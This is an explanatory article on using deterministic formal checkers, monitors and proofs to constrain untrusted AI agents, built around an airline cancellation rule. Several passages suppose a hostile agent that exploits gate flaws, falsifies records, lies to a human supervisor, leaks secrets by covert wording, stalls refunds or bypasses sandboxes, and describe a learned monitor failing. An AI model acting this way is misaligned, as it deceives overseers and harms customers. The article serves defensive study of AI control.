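# Can deterministic formal checking enforce constraints on AI systems without trusting them?

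## What is a deterministic checker, and what does it check?

A deterministic checker is a computer program that tests an input against fixed rules and always returns the same verdict for the same input. It is not trained on data. The most familiar kind is the compiler, which rejects source code that breaks the rules of a programming language. Mathematicians use other kinds to confirm proofs, and companies use others to decide which files each employee may open.

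Some researchers and engineers want to put such checkers around AI agents. An agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that look up a record, issue a refund or cancel a booking. The model writes out a tool call and ordinary software executes it. Training and instructions can make harmful calls rarer, but nobody can predict with certainty what the model will write. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by engineers at Amazon's cloud business, therefore advises companies to treat the model as untrusted and check its tool calls from outside. Checkers can also examine code that a model writes before anyone runs it.

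A *constraint*, or specification, is a statement in a formal language that the checker tests an input against. A *policy* is a set of constraints on what an agent may do. A *gate* is a checker that an action or a piece of code must pass before it can take effect. A gate is useful only under *complete mediation*, which means that every action of the constrained system goes through it. If an agent can also reach the booking system through the web page that the staff use, a gate on its tool calls does not constrain it.

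### A rule for cancelling flights

Much of the research on gates for agents uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, summarise the airline's cancellation policy. The agent may cancel a business-class booking. It may cancel any other booking only within 24 hours of purchase, or if the customer has travel insurance, or if the airline has cancelled a flight. A simpler version is enough here. Call a booking "refundable" if its class, age or insurance entitles the customer to cancel. The agent may then call cancel(b) only if booking b is refundable or the airline cancelled the flight:

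`for every booking b: cancel(b) → refundable(b) ∨ airline_cancelled(b)`

The arrow means "only if" and ∨ means "or". To evaluate the formula for a booking, a checker needs two facts, both in the airline's records. The formula does not include the customer's story or the agent's reasons, so the verdict cannot depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. The formula forbids some cancellations but requires none, so an agent that refused every cancellation request would satisfy it.

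### What the checkers take in and return

A **type checker** reads a program's text before the program runs and either accepts it or lists errors. A compiler usually contains one, and translates the program into machine instructions if the check succeeds. Types are labels such as "whole number" or "text", but programmers can define stricter ones. For the airline, a programmer could define a type CancellableBooking whose values only one function can create, have that function look up the two facts, and write cancel so that it accepts only that type. Code that tries to cancel an ordinary booking would then not compile. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) recommends this style for AI-written code. One example in the lecture replaces a function that returns yes or no to "is this an e-mail address?" with one that turns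 the text into a value of type ValidEmail, so that later code cannot receive an unchecked address by accident.

A checker that judges a program before it runs can reject one that would have run correctly. Course notes from the University of Iowa give a small example: the program "if true then 1 else false" always produces the number 1, yet their type checker rejects it because one branch holds a number and the other a truth value. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts something that breaks the constraint, and *complete* if it never rejects something that satisfies it. The Iowa type checker is sound but incomplete. Neither property is much use alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, so no automatic checker that always finishes can be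 both sound and complete for programs in general. Designers therefore have to choose which kind of error to allow. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list compilers and program verifiers as sound, and most bug-finding tools as complete. For a gate, soundness matters more, because a wrongful refusal wastes some work, while a wrongful acceptance may cancel someone's flight.

An **SMT solver** (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data, and determines whether any values make it true. Microsoft Research's *Z3* is widely used. The guide *SMT solving* lists three possible answers: satisfiable, unsatisfiable and unknown. To check a rule, engineers usually give the solver the rule's negation. Suppose the cancellation code cancels a booking when the ticket is refundable or the flight is marked "delayed". The formula then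 describes a booking that this code would cancel even though the ticket is not refundable and the airline has not cancelled the flight. The solver returns "satisfiable", along with an example, a non-refundable ticket on a delayed flight. "Unsatisfiable" would mean that no such booking could exist. "Unknown" typically means that the solver ran out of time or memory, and a sound gate must treat it as a refusal. Time limits also make the check slightly less deterministic, since a slow computer may run out of time on a formula that a fast one can settle.

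A **model checker** takes a finite model of a system's possible states and the steps between them, and a property that every run should have. It examines all the runs the model allows and returns either a confirmation or a run that breaks the property. This suits rules about order. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to look up a reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if that was within 24 hours. Each step looks sensible, but the plan can reach cancellation without first confirming that the customer has not already flown part of the trip, which the policy requires. A model checker would return that path. *Soteria* instead uses Dafny, a program verifier that works by logical proof and also rejects the plan before the agent uses any tool. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,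 names SPIN and NuSMV as standard model checkers. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon describe the method as automatic, sound and complete "with respect to the model". Model checking avoids the limits set by Rice's theorem because its verdict covers only the finite model. The verdict does not establish that the real system behaves like the model.

A **proof assistant**, such as Lean or Rocq, checks a proof of a mathematical statement. The statement can be about a program, such as "for every booking and every state of the database, if this function cancels the booking, then the booking was refundable or the airline had cancelled the flight." A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which testing cannot. Finding a proof may take a person or an AI system a lot of work, but they can use any method, because only a small component called the *kernel* decides whether to accept the proof.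 According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's kernel only checks proofs in one minimal language; the commands that help people construct proofs just produce input for the kernel, so a bug in them cannot make it accept a false theorem. Rocq's documentation calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true.

A **runtime policy engine** checks requests while the system is running. Each request states who wants to do what with which arguments, and the engine returns "allow" or "deny". AWS announced the general release of one for agents in March 2026, in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Its rules are written in Cedar, a language without loops, so evaluation always ends. The engine blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. AWS promises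 identical decisions for identical requests, which holds if the current time counts as part of the request. One of its sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, so the same refund can be allowed on Monday and denied on Tuesday.

For every gate, it matters where the inputs come from. In an AWS example, a rule allows a bulk discount for "Platinum" customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the language model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A gate can compare a quantity with a limit whoever supplied it. But if the airline's gate took the value of refundable(b) from the agent's message, it would be checking the agent's claim about the booking, not the booking itself.

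### Learned monitors

Many companies guard their agents with a *learned monitor* instead, usually a second language model that judges whether a proposed action is acceptable. *PolicyGuard* (2026) is an example from the same airline benchmark. It uses language models to turn the written policy into a checklist for each tool, then uses another model to judge the agent's calls against the checklist and the conversation.

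The main difference between a deterministic checker and a language model is that the checker's answers can be traced to a written rule and predicted from it. With its randomness switched off, a language model can also give the same answer to the same text, but that answer comes from numbers set in training, and nobody can point to the rule behind it or use a written rule to work out the next one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that PolicyGuard's developers saw its quality drop when they swapped in a different model as judge. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in the online shop of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where the policy requires the agent to establish a customer's identity before anything else. An agent under the learned monitor DynaGuard skipped this step and read out the order details of a customer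 named Sofia Li, and the monitor did not prevent it. A fixed rule requiring the identity call before the order-details call would have caught this every time.

People still use learned monitors because some requirements are hard to write as formulas. *PROBE* (2026) tests agents in a flight-booking environment with 20 policies. A fixed test over the tool calls, replies and database is enough for 16 of them. During training, a language model helps check the other four, including policies that depend on what a sentence means, such as whether the agent obtained the customer's explicit confirmation and whether it revealed internal pricing.

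### Two calls at the gate

A gate can be easy to install. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds one to τ²-bench by replacing a single function that all the agent's tool calls already pass through. When the gate blocks a call, the agent receives an ordinary error message. Without a check like this, the booking tool may well carry out any call the agent makes, even one that isn't permitted.

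Suppose a customer wants to cancel booking B1. The agent writes cancel(B1). The gate holds the call and looks up B1 in the airline's records. The records show that the ticket is refundable and the flight is still scheduled, so refundable(B1) is true and airline_cancelled(B1) is false. The condition "refundable(B1) or airline_cancelled(B1)" is therefore true, so the gate releases the call and the booking system cancels the ticket.

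Uddin and colleagues reproduce a real benchmark record of a refusal. A simulated customer, Amelia Rossi, wants to cancel reservation SI5UKW and says she won't accept "no". The agent reads that the reservation is a basic-economy trip from Miami to Phoenix, booked on 11 May 2024 without insurance, but proposes the cancellation anyway. The gate checks the stored record and finds that the cabin is not business class, the 24 hours have passed, there is no insurance and the airline has not cancelled any flights. Both facts in the simplified rule are false, so the condition is false. The gate drops the call and returns the reason to the agent, which explains the policy to the customer and refers her to a human supervisor. The reservation stays unchanged, which the benchmark counts as the correct outcome.

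Uddin and colleagues stress that their gate only verifies calls and does not pick tools or fetch missing records. If a rule requires evidence that the agent has not yet retrieved, the gate sends the call back for revision. A missing record does not count as a violation unless the rule requires that evidence. To make the gate sound for the airline rule, an engineer would have to require evidence of the booking's status, so that the agent cannot cancel a booking whose status is unknown.

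### What the verdict rests on

The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for it to hold: the checker, any compiler and runtime underneath it, the hardware, and the stated assumptions. For the airline's gate, it includes the assumption of complete mediation and the database that supplies the two facts, but not the language model. Even a careful check of a mathematical proof has a trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives a procedure for checking proofs from people who may be trying to cheat, then lists what the user still relies on, including Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, the sandbox that contains the suspect code, and a person having written down the right theorem.

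That last item differs in kind from the others. People who apply formal methods to AI security distinguish two gaps that lead to failures. The *spec-implementation gap* is the difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. The solver exposed such a gap in the code that cancelled tickets on delayed flights. The *world-spec gap* is the difference between what a specification requires and what people need to be true in the world. The airline rule also has a world-spec gap, because it doesn't cover passengers who have already flown, although the benchmark's policy does. A customer could fly from Miami to Phoenix on a refundable return ticket and then cancel the whole booking, and the gate would evaluate the formula correctly and let the call through.

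A proof can close the spec-implementation gap, within the limits of its trusted base, but not the world-spec gap, because the checker receives the specification as an input and has nothing else to compare it with. The world-spec gap can be easy to overlook. In τ-bench's shop, for example, refunds must go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues translate this into a condition that accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". They call the translation faithful, but it omits the word "existing". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks that the customer has such a card, the condition also accepts a gift card that does not exist.

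## Why can a check hold whatever the checked system wants?

The airline's gate blocked the cancellation of Amelia Rossi's reservation because of a few database entries. It would have blocked a malicious agent, or one that a customer had tricked, for the same reason. But such a check protects the airline only under certain conditions, most of which security engineers worked out more than fifty years ago for human users. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel advised the Air Force to assume that some legitimate user is hostile and can run any program, and to put a "reference monitor" between each program and everything it tries to read, change or run. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

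### The argument and its premises

For an AI system, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Complete mediation.* Every action that the system issues passes through the gate.
2. *Soundness.* The gate never releases an action that breaks the constraint.
3. *Integrity.* The system cannot rewrite the constraint or the checker, or falsify the facts that the checker reads.
4. *Adequacy.* No series of actions that all satisfy the constraint causes the harm that people want to prevent.
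5. *No other effects.* The system affects the world only through the actions that the gate sees.

Therefore the system does not cause that harm, whatever it wants.

If the harm happened, the system must have caused it through its actions, and those actions must have passed the gate. But the gate releases only actions that satisfy the constraint, and no series of such actions causes the harm, so the harm cannot have happened. These premises do not mention the system's goals, so nobody has to find out what those goals are. Making the premises true is the difficult part, and some are much harder to establish than others.

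Soundness is the one premise that mathematics can settle, because it concerns only a program and a formula. Testing is a poor substitute for proof if the constrained system may be hostile. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a computer to test its security. A successful break-in reveals some of the flaws, but the owner learns nothing about the flaws the team missed. Suppose the airline's gate released a cancellation whenever the database took too long to answer. An honest agent would seldom benefit from this, but an agent seeking refunds could send its requests when the database was busy. A proof would rule out such a case, as long as the trusted base beneath it has no flaws.

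Complete mediation is mostly a matter of engineering. Bartoli, in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, calls it the core of access control today. Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that lacked it. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

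Engineers have to protect the integrity of the facts as well as the formula. If the airline's agent had a second tool for correcting customer records, it could mark Rossi's ticket as insured and then cancel it. The gate would evaluate its rule correctly on a false record. Engineers prevent this by controlling which programs can write to which records, but they can make mistakes in those permissions.

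The premise that the system has no other effects is harder to secure. The airline's agent refers some customers to a human supervisor. A manipulative agent could falsely tell the supervisor that the airline had cancelled Rossi's flight, and the supervisor might then cancel the booking by hand. Engineers could send the agent's messages through the gate too, but the constraint would then have to define which messages are honest. Computers also have unintended physical effects. For example, the time a program takes to answer can reveal information about the data it is working on. Engineers can close the channels they know about, but they cannot prove that they have found them all.

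People have to judge whether a rule is adequate. If the rule lets an agent upgrade a ticket to business class and cancel it a minute later, only the airline can decide whether that is acceptable. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) describes an agent that has to delete two files and deletes every text file, which satisfies the requirement that those two files be gone.

### Proving a gate safe for every possible action

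A proof can cover a system that nobody understands if it assumes nothing about that system. Program verifiers can avoid such assumptions with an operation called *havoc*, which gives a variable an arbitrary value, so anything proved afterwards must hold for every value the variable could have. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies havoc to AI agents. Its proof, written for the program verifier Dafny, represents the language model as a procedure with no body. Dafny is given only the type of action the procedure returns, so the proof must hold for every action of that type.

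Let A be the set of all actions that the agent can express. Let s be the state of the surrounding software and its records before an action, and s′ the state afterwards. Let e be the resulting event in the outside world, which may be "nothing happens", and let Π be the policy. Moon and Varshney prove a statement of this form:

`for every reachable state s, every action a in A, and every e and s′ that can follow: Π(s, a, e, s′)`

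In the airline's case, Π requires that if e is the cancellation of booking b, then refundable(b) or airline_cancelled(b) was true in state s. If the agent issues cancel(b) and at least one of these facts is true, the gate releases the call and the policy holds. If both are false, the gate drops the call, so no cancellation occurs and the policy still holds. If the agent issues any other action, the gate never turns it into a cancellation. These cases cover every action in A. Since the reasoning works in every reachable state, it also covers action sequences of any length, however cleverly the agent plans them and however likely it is to attempt a forbidden cancellation.

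The airline's gate is only a few lines long, but the software around a real agent is much longer, so Moon and Varshney split the proof in two. They first prove that a short abstract machine obeys the policy whatever actions it receives. They then prove that the behavior of a detailed model of the real program matches that of the abstract machine. Both start in matching states, and whenever the program takes a step in response to an action, the abstract machine can take a matching step in response to the same action. If a run of the program broke the policy, the matching run of the abstract machine would break it too, which the first proof rules out.

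Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building agents. The agent has four kinds of action, and the policy lets it read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny checked the proof for each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney gave the Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They had to test this because the proof covers the detailed model and not the running Python. The proof also leaves out timing, hardware and programs that run at the same time.

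The example is small, and its policy is simpler than the airline's, but it shows what remains in the trusted base once the language model is removed from it: the policy, the match between modelled events and real ones, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into an action. Moon and Varshney list three ways in which a verified system could still fail. The proof might fail, an effect might bypass the modelled interface, or the policy might not capture what people intended. Dafny detects only the first. The second corresponds to the engineering premises and the third to adequacy.

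The strength of the guarantee also depends on what A contains. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", a single permitted action can do almost anything on the computer, so a proof about the gate guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney therefore want the designers of agent software to offer narrow sets of actions. For the airline, a tool that cancels one booking is much easier to constrain than one that runs any database command.

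Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable model cannot weaken their guarantee. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action in A. It is less clearly true of the assumption that nothing bypasses the interface, because a more capable system is more likely to find a way around it. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and let programs gain privileges they should not have had. They recommend running verified agent software inside a sandbox, which confines a program to part of the computer, but common sandboxes depend on the same kernel.

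### Hard to find, easy to check

A gate only has to look up two facts to check a cancellation. Checking a whole program is much harder, and Rice's theorem rules out an automatic checker that always gives the right answer. One way around this is to require whoever supplies the program to also supply a proof that it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996) developed this idea, called *proof-carrying code*, for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. Users wanted to run packet filters, small programs that pick out certain network messages, inside the operating system's core, or kernel. A faulty or hostile filter there could damage anything on the machine. In their scheme, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the user submits machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys it. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

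One of their examples resembles the airline rule. The kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a user's program may overwrite its data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel goes through the submitted instructions and works out a formula that must be true for the code to be safe. If the code overwrites the data without looking at the tag, the formula (leaving aside the conditions for reading memory) is

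`writable(data)`

If the code first reads the tag and skips the write when the tag is zero, the formula is

`tag ≠ 0 → writable(data)`

The policy guarantees the formula that includes the condition on the tag, so its proof is trivial. Nobody can prove that the data is always writable, because the tag may be zero.

The user cannot cheat by proving something easier, because the kernel derives the formula from the code it receives. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof fails. Sometimes an altered program still passes, but Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that such a program is also safe. A digital signature would show only who produced the code, and Necula notes that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

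The kernel checked a proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, but producing one was harder. Necula and Lee automated this step for their packet filters, which contain no loops, but they expected no automatic method to work for all programs. The checker itself can be very simple. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* presents one for proof-carrying code with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, including the logic and the definition of safety.

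To check a formal proof, a program reads each step and confirms that it follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Finding the proof takes more effort, because there are many possible steps at every point and most lead nowhere. This difference makes the method attractive for AI, since the AI system that does the searching can be wrong thousands of times, or even hostile, without weakening the guarantee.

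Proof assistants had used the same division of labour since the 1970s. Paulson (2022) recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the computer scientist Robin Milner's early proof assistant, Stanford LCF, kept running out of memory because it stored every proof in full. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner made "theorem" a data type whose values programs could create only by applying the rules of logic. The type CancellableBooking protects the airline's cancellation code in the same way. Users of LCF could write whatever search programs they liked. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) explain in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that these programs, called tactics, lie outside the trusted proof kernel, like the commands that build proofs in Lean.

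The de Bruijn criterion, which Rocq satisfies, instead requires keeping the full proof so that a separate small program can check it later. LCF leaves no proof to inspect, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. Paulson notes that if the proof is stored, sceptics can write their own checker and trust only that and the logic. Stored proofs suit an untrusted AI system better, since the people relying on a proof can run several independent checkers on it. Neither approach closes the world-spec gap, which Paulson sees as a major concern when people formalise real-world problems. He complains about security proofs whose models seem designed to give the desired result.

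The most widespread descendant of this idea is bytecode verification. Java and .NET programs usually arrive as bytecode, a compact form of instructions, which the receiving computer verifies before running. According to Meijer, this check establishes memory safety, correct use of types and proper access control, though the computer must still check at run time that a program stays within the bounds of its lists. Meijer wants to extend the method to AI agents, which would have to prove a whole plan safe before taking the first step. The airline's agent would submit its lookups, calculations and cancellation together, with a proof that no path through the plan cancels a booking that fails the rule.

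### Proving things about the network itself

A gate does not examine the neural network. Some researchers have tried something more ambitious, which is to prove that a network itself behaves well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer and one task, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the researchers looked for proofs that a network's accuracy was at least some value.

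One can always prove this by running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives an exact result but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whatever they attended to. Using part of this knowledge, Gross and colleagues needed to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, arranged in the worst order.

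| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Replace more of the network with simplified descriptions | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Some other short proofs could guarantee only an accuracy close to zero, because a simplified description of a network is never quite right and a proof must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. In the real networks the errors stayed small, but the worst case grew rapidly from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, there may be no short proof to find, and it helps little that checking a proof is easier than finding one.

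Some advocates of formal methods for AI security read this as close to a negative result. Even the proof that reached 95% requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Going from 64 numbers to the roughly 100,000 word fragments of a typical language model would multiply that computation by nearly four billion, even if the network still had only one layer and four inputs. These advocates conclude that the effort should go into the software around the network. That seems right for anyone who wants a guarantee about a current model. The paper's approach has still had some influence as a way of testing explanations of a network, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this purpose.

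Even if a proof of this kind took little compute, it would not replace a gate. It bounds average accuracy over random inputs, and a network that is 99.92% accurate still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, so an attacker would pick one of those. The proof also requires a formula for the correct behavior, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" but not for "do not deceive the customer".

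*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower aim and uses much larger models. For a single prompt, its program bounds the probability that the model's response has some property, such as containing no insecure code. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. The program always extends the most probable unfinished branch and uses a fixed test to judge each completed response. If the responses found so far that pass have a total probability of 60%, and those that fail have 15%, the true probability of passing is between 60% and 85%. Exploring more of the tree can only narrow this range.

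Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each task, many of them built to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the model's response would fail the test more than 10% of the time. On a task about toxic language, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, while random sampling of responses proved only 34 with the same computing budget. On insecure code, BEAVER proved 155 prompts risky and 25 safe for the same model, and left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. The team also tested two models that reason in writing before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so checking only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

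These are proofs about large models, but they cover only responses of at most 32 tokens, for one prompt at a time and one randomness setting. A new version of the model needs a new calculation. The proofs are also only as reliable as the test they use, and the toxicity test is itself a neural network. For the airline, a proof that the agent had at most a 1% chance of attempting a forbidden cancellation would still allow up to about a hundred attempts in 10,000 such conversations, and the gate would stop all of them. However, BEAVER can bound the probability that a model's reply is abusive, which a rule about cancellations would not address. Moon and Varshney propose combining a proof for the agent's actions with probability bounds for what it writes.

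## Which constraints can a checker enforce, and which can it not?

An agent that breaks the airline's cancellation rule does so with one particular call, which the gate can refuse. Some other reasonable requirements can't be enforced this way, because no single call breaks them. Suppose the airline wants every customer with a right to a refund to get one eventually. An agent can break this requirement by postponing the refund every day, without ever making a call that a gate could refuse.

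In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce if it follows a single run of a system (the sequence of actions the system takes) and can only stop the run or let it continue. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are both of this kind.

### Rules with a point of violation

Schneider's main example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Suppose that the airline's agent can read a secret file of planned fares and can also write to customers. The airline decides that the agent may not send any message once it has read the file. To enforce this, a monitor has to remember only whether the agent has read the file yet. Schneider represents such a monitor as a *security automaton*, which has a number of states and, for each state, a list of permitted actions and the states they lead to:

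```
start --> CLEAN      read secret file   --> EXPOSED
                     any other action   --> CLEAN

          EXPOSED    any action but send --> EXPOSED
```

The automaton has no entry for sending a message in the state EXPOSED, so the monitor stops the agent if it tries. A short run looks like this:

| Action the agent attempts | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "Which flight are you on?" | CLEAN | allow | CLEAN |
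| Read secret file | CLEAN | allow | EXPOSED |
| Look up the flight | EXPOSED | allow | EXPOSED |
| Send "Your flight is on time" | EXPOSED | stop | (run ends) |

The agent tries to send a message twice and gets different verdicts, because the verdict depends on what it did in between. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same point about sending e-mail, which is not malicious in itself. Schneider warns that the automaton enforces the airline's rule only if "send" covers every way of getting a message out, some of which may be obscure. A calendar invitation with a note in it would count as sending.

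The rule about the secret file is a *safety property*. This means that whenever a run breaks the rule, it does so at some finite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. If σ is a run and P the rule:

`σ breaks P → for some i, every run that begins with the first i steps of σ breaks P`

"Safety" here is a technical term that covers the property "the agent never mentions the weather" but not "the agent eventually calls an ambulance."

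Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor can use only the actions so far. If those actions break the rule but later ones could still bring the run into compliance, the monitor must stop the run anyway, because the system might halt there. This also cuts off runs that would have ended well. And if a bad run never reaches a point where the actions so far break the rule, the monitor never stops it. Safety properties have the practical advantage of being easy to combine. Each monitor only removes runs, so an engineer can write ten rules separately and enforce them all by running ten monitors side by side.

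### Requirements that one run cannot settle

The requirement that every entitled customer eventually gets a refund is a *liveness property*. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay in the next step. In Schneider's example of an online seller, a security automaton can ensure that once a customer has paid, the seller takes no action other than delivering the service, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. According to *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), every requirement on single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property, so one can always ask which part a monitor could enforce. For refunds, a monitor could prevent payments to the wrong person, but not endless delay.

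Adding a deadline makes "the refund arrives within 60 seconds" a safety property, because nothing can repair a missed deadline. A monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Schneider notes that such a monitor can enforce a deadline measured in the system's own steps instead of seconds, because a halted system takes no more steps. However, halting the system satisfies the formula without delivering the refund.

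A checker can't always tell from a single run whether a message reveals a secret. Suppose the airline requires that the agent's messages reveal nothing about the secret file, and the agent writes "Your flight is on time." If it would have written this whatever the file contained, the message reveals nothing. But the agent might have arranged with an accomplice to write these words if fares are about to rise, and "Your flight is currently on time" if they are not. Nobody can tell from this one run which is the case, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different.

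Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. The classic example is noninterference, which requires that removing all the commands of users with a high security clearance would change nothing that users with a low clearance observe. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

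A program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among the three, can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Its set of possible outputs therefore does not depend on the secret. A second program that always outputs the secret bit reveals it every time, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program. A monitor that accepts every run of the first program must therefore accept every run of the second.

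A monitor can, however, enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak. The automaton for the secret file does this by preventing the agent from sending anything after it reads the file, so its messages cannot depend on the file's contents. The drawback for the airline appears in the last line of the table, where the monitor stopped a message that was probably harmless.

### Monitors that change the agent's actions

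The airline's gate drops a forbidden call and lets the agent continue. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied how much more a monitor can enforce with such powers. They compared monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also drop single actions, insert new ones, or do both (*edit automata*).

They required a monitor to be *transparent* as well as sound. A transparent monitor does not change the meaning of what a program does if the program was already obeying the rule. Without this requirement, a monitor could block everything and still be sound.

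The extra powers add less than one might expect. If the program could attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor has to release each action of an obedient program before it examines the next, then all these monitors can enforce only safety properties. This is because a run may have broken the rule so far, but later actions could still repair it. The monitor has to alter the run in case it ends there, but if the program then does repair it, the monitor has interfered with an obedient program.

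Editing helps when different sequences of actions are equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of the San Francisco cable car, where a passenger has to show a ticket either before or after boarding. If she boards without showing it, the monitor inserts the action "show ticket to driver". She can still show it herself afterwards, because showing a ticket twice counts the same as showing it once. A monitor that can only halt has no good option when she boards, since she may or may not be about to show her ticket.

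An edit automaton can also delay an action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both. A gate that must decide on each payment immediately cannot do this. If it releases the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment cannot be reversed. If it blocks the payment, it obstructs an agent that would have confirmed. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations it can recognise from its memory and the facts available to it. Letting the gate substitute one call for another does not expand this set.

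Most of today's agents are in the position Ray describes. An agent usually waits for the result of one tool call before it writes the next. So if it needs the receipt number to write the confirmation, holding back the payment would leave both sides waiting.

### Judging a whole program before it runs

Schneider's result does not cover compilers and program verifiers, because they work from the program's text, which determines every run the program could make. They can therefore prove some things that a monitor cannot establish. If a program is just the two lines `cancel(b)` and `refund(b)`, a verifier can prove that a refund follows every cancellation, as long as both functions finish. For secrecy, a verifier can take two copies of a program, give them different secrets, and try to prove that their outputs are always the same. Clarkson and Schneider show that the usual way of proving safety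 properties extends to hyperproperties that a fixed number of runs can refute.

Analysis can also make a monitor more useful. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program must close all its files before it exits. A halting monitor normally cannot enforce this, because when the program opens a file, the monitor cannot determine whether the program will close it. But if another tool has already inserted a closing instruction at every exit, the monitor can safely let the program open files.

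A checker can do all this only if it has a program to analyse. A language model that picks its tool calls one at a time does not provide one, which is a good reason to have agents submit a whole plan in advance, as Meijer proposes.

Even with the full text, no checker can be right about every program. Suppose a checker always finished and always determined correctly whether a program can cancel the non-refundable booking B2. If we took any program P that has no access to the booking system and added a line at the end that cancels B2, the new program would cancel B2 exactly if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem generalises this argument.

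A sound checker therefore rejects whatever it fails to verify, including some programs that would have done no harm. The type CancellableBooking, which only a function that looks up the two facts can create, gives a small example. Suppose a programmer writes:

```
if refundable(b):
    fee = 0
else:
    fee = 50

if fee == 0:
    cancel(b)
```

This program obeys the airline's rule. It cancels the booking only if the fee is 0, and the fee is 0 only if the ticket is refundable. But the type checker rejects the program because `cancel` accepts only a CancellableBooking, and `b` is an ordinary booking. The checker tracks types but not the connection between the fee and the ticket. The programmer can fix this by passing `b` to the function that creates a CancellableBooking and cancelling only if that succeeds.

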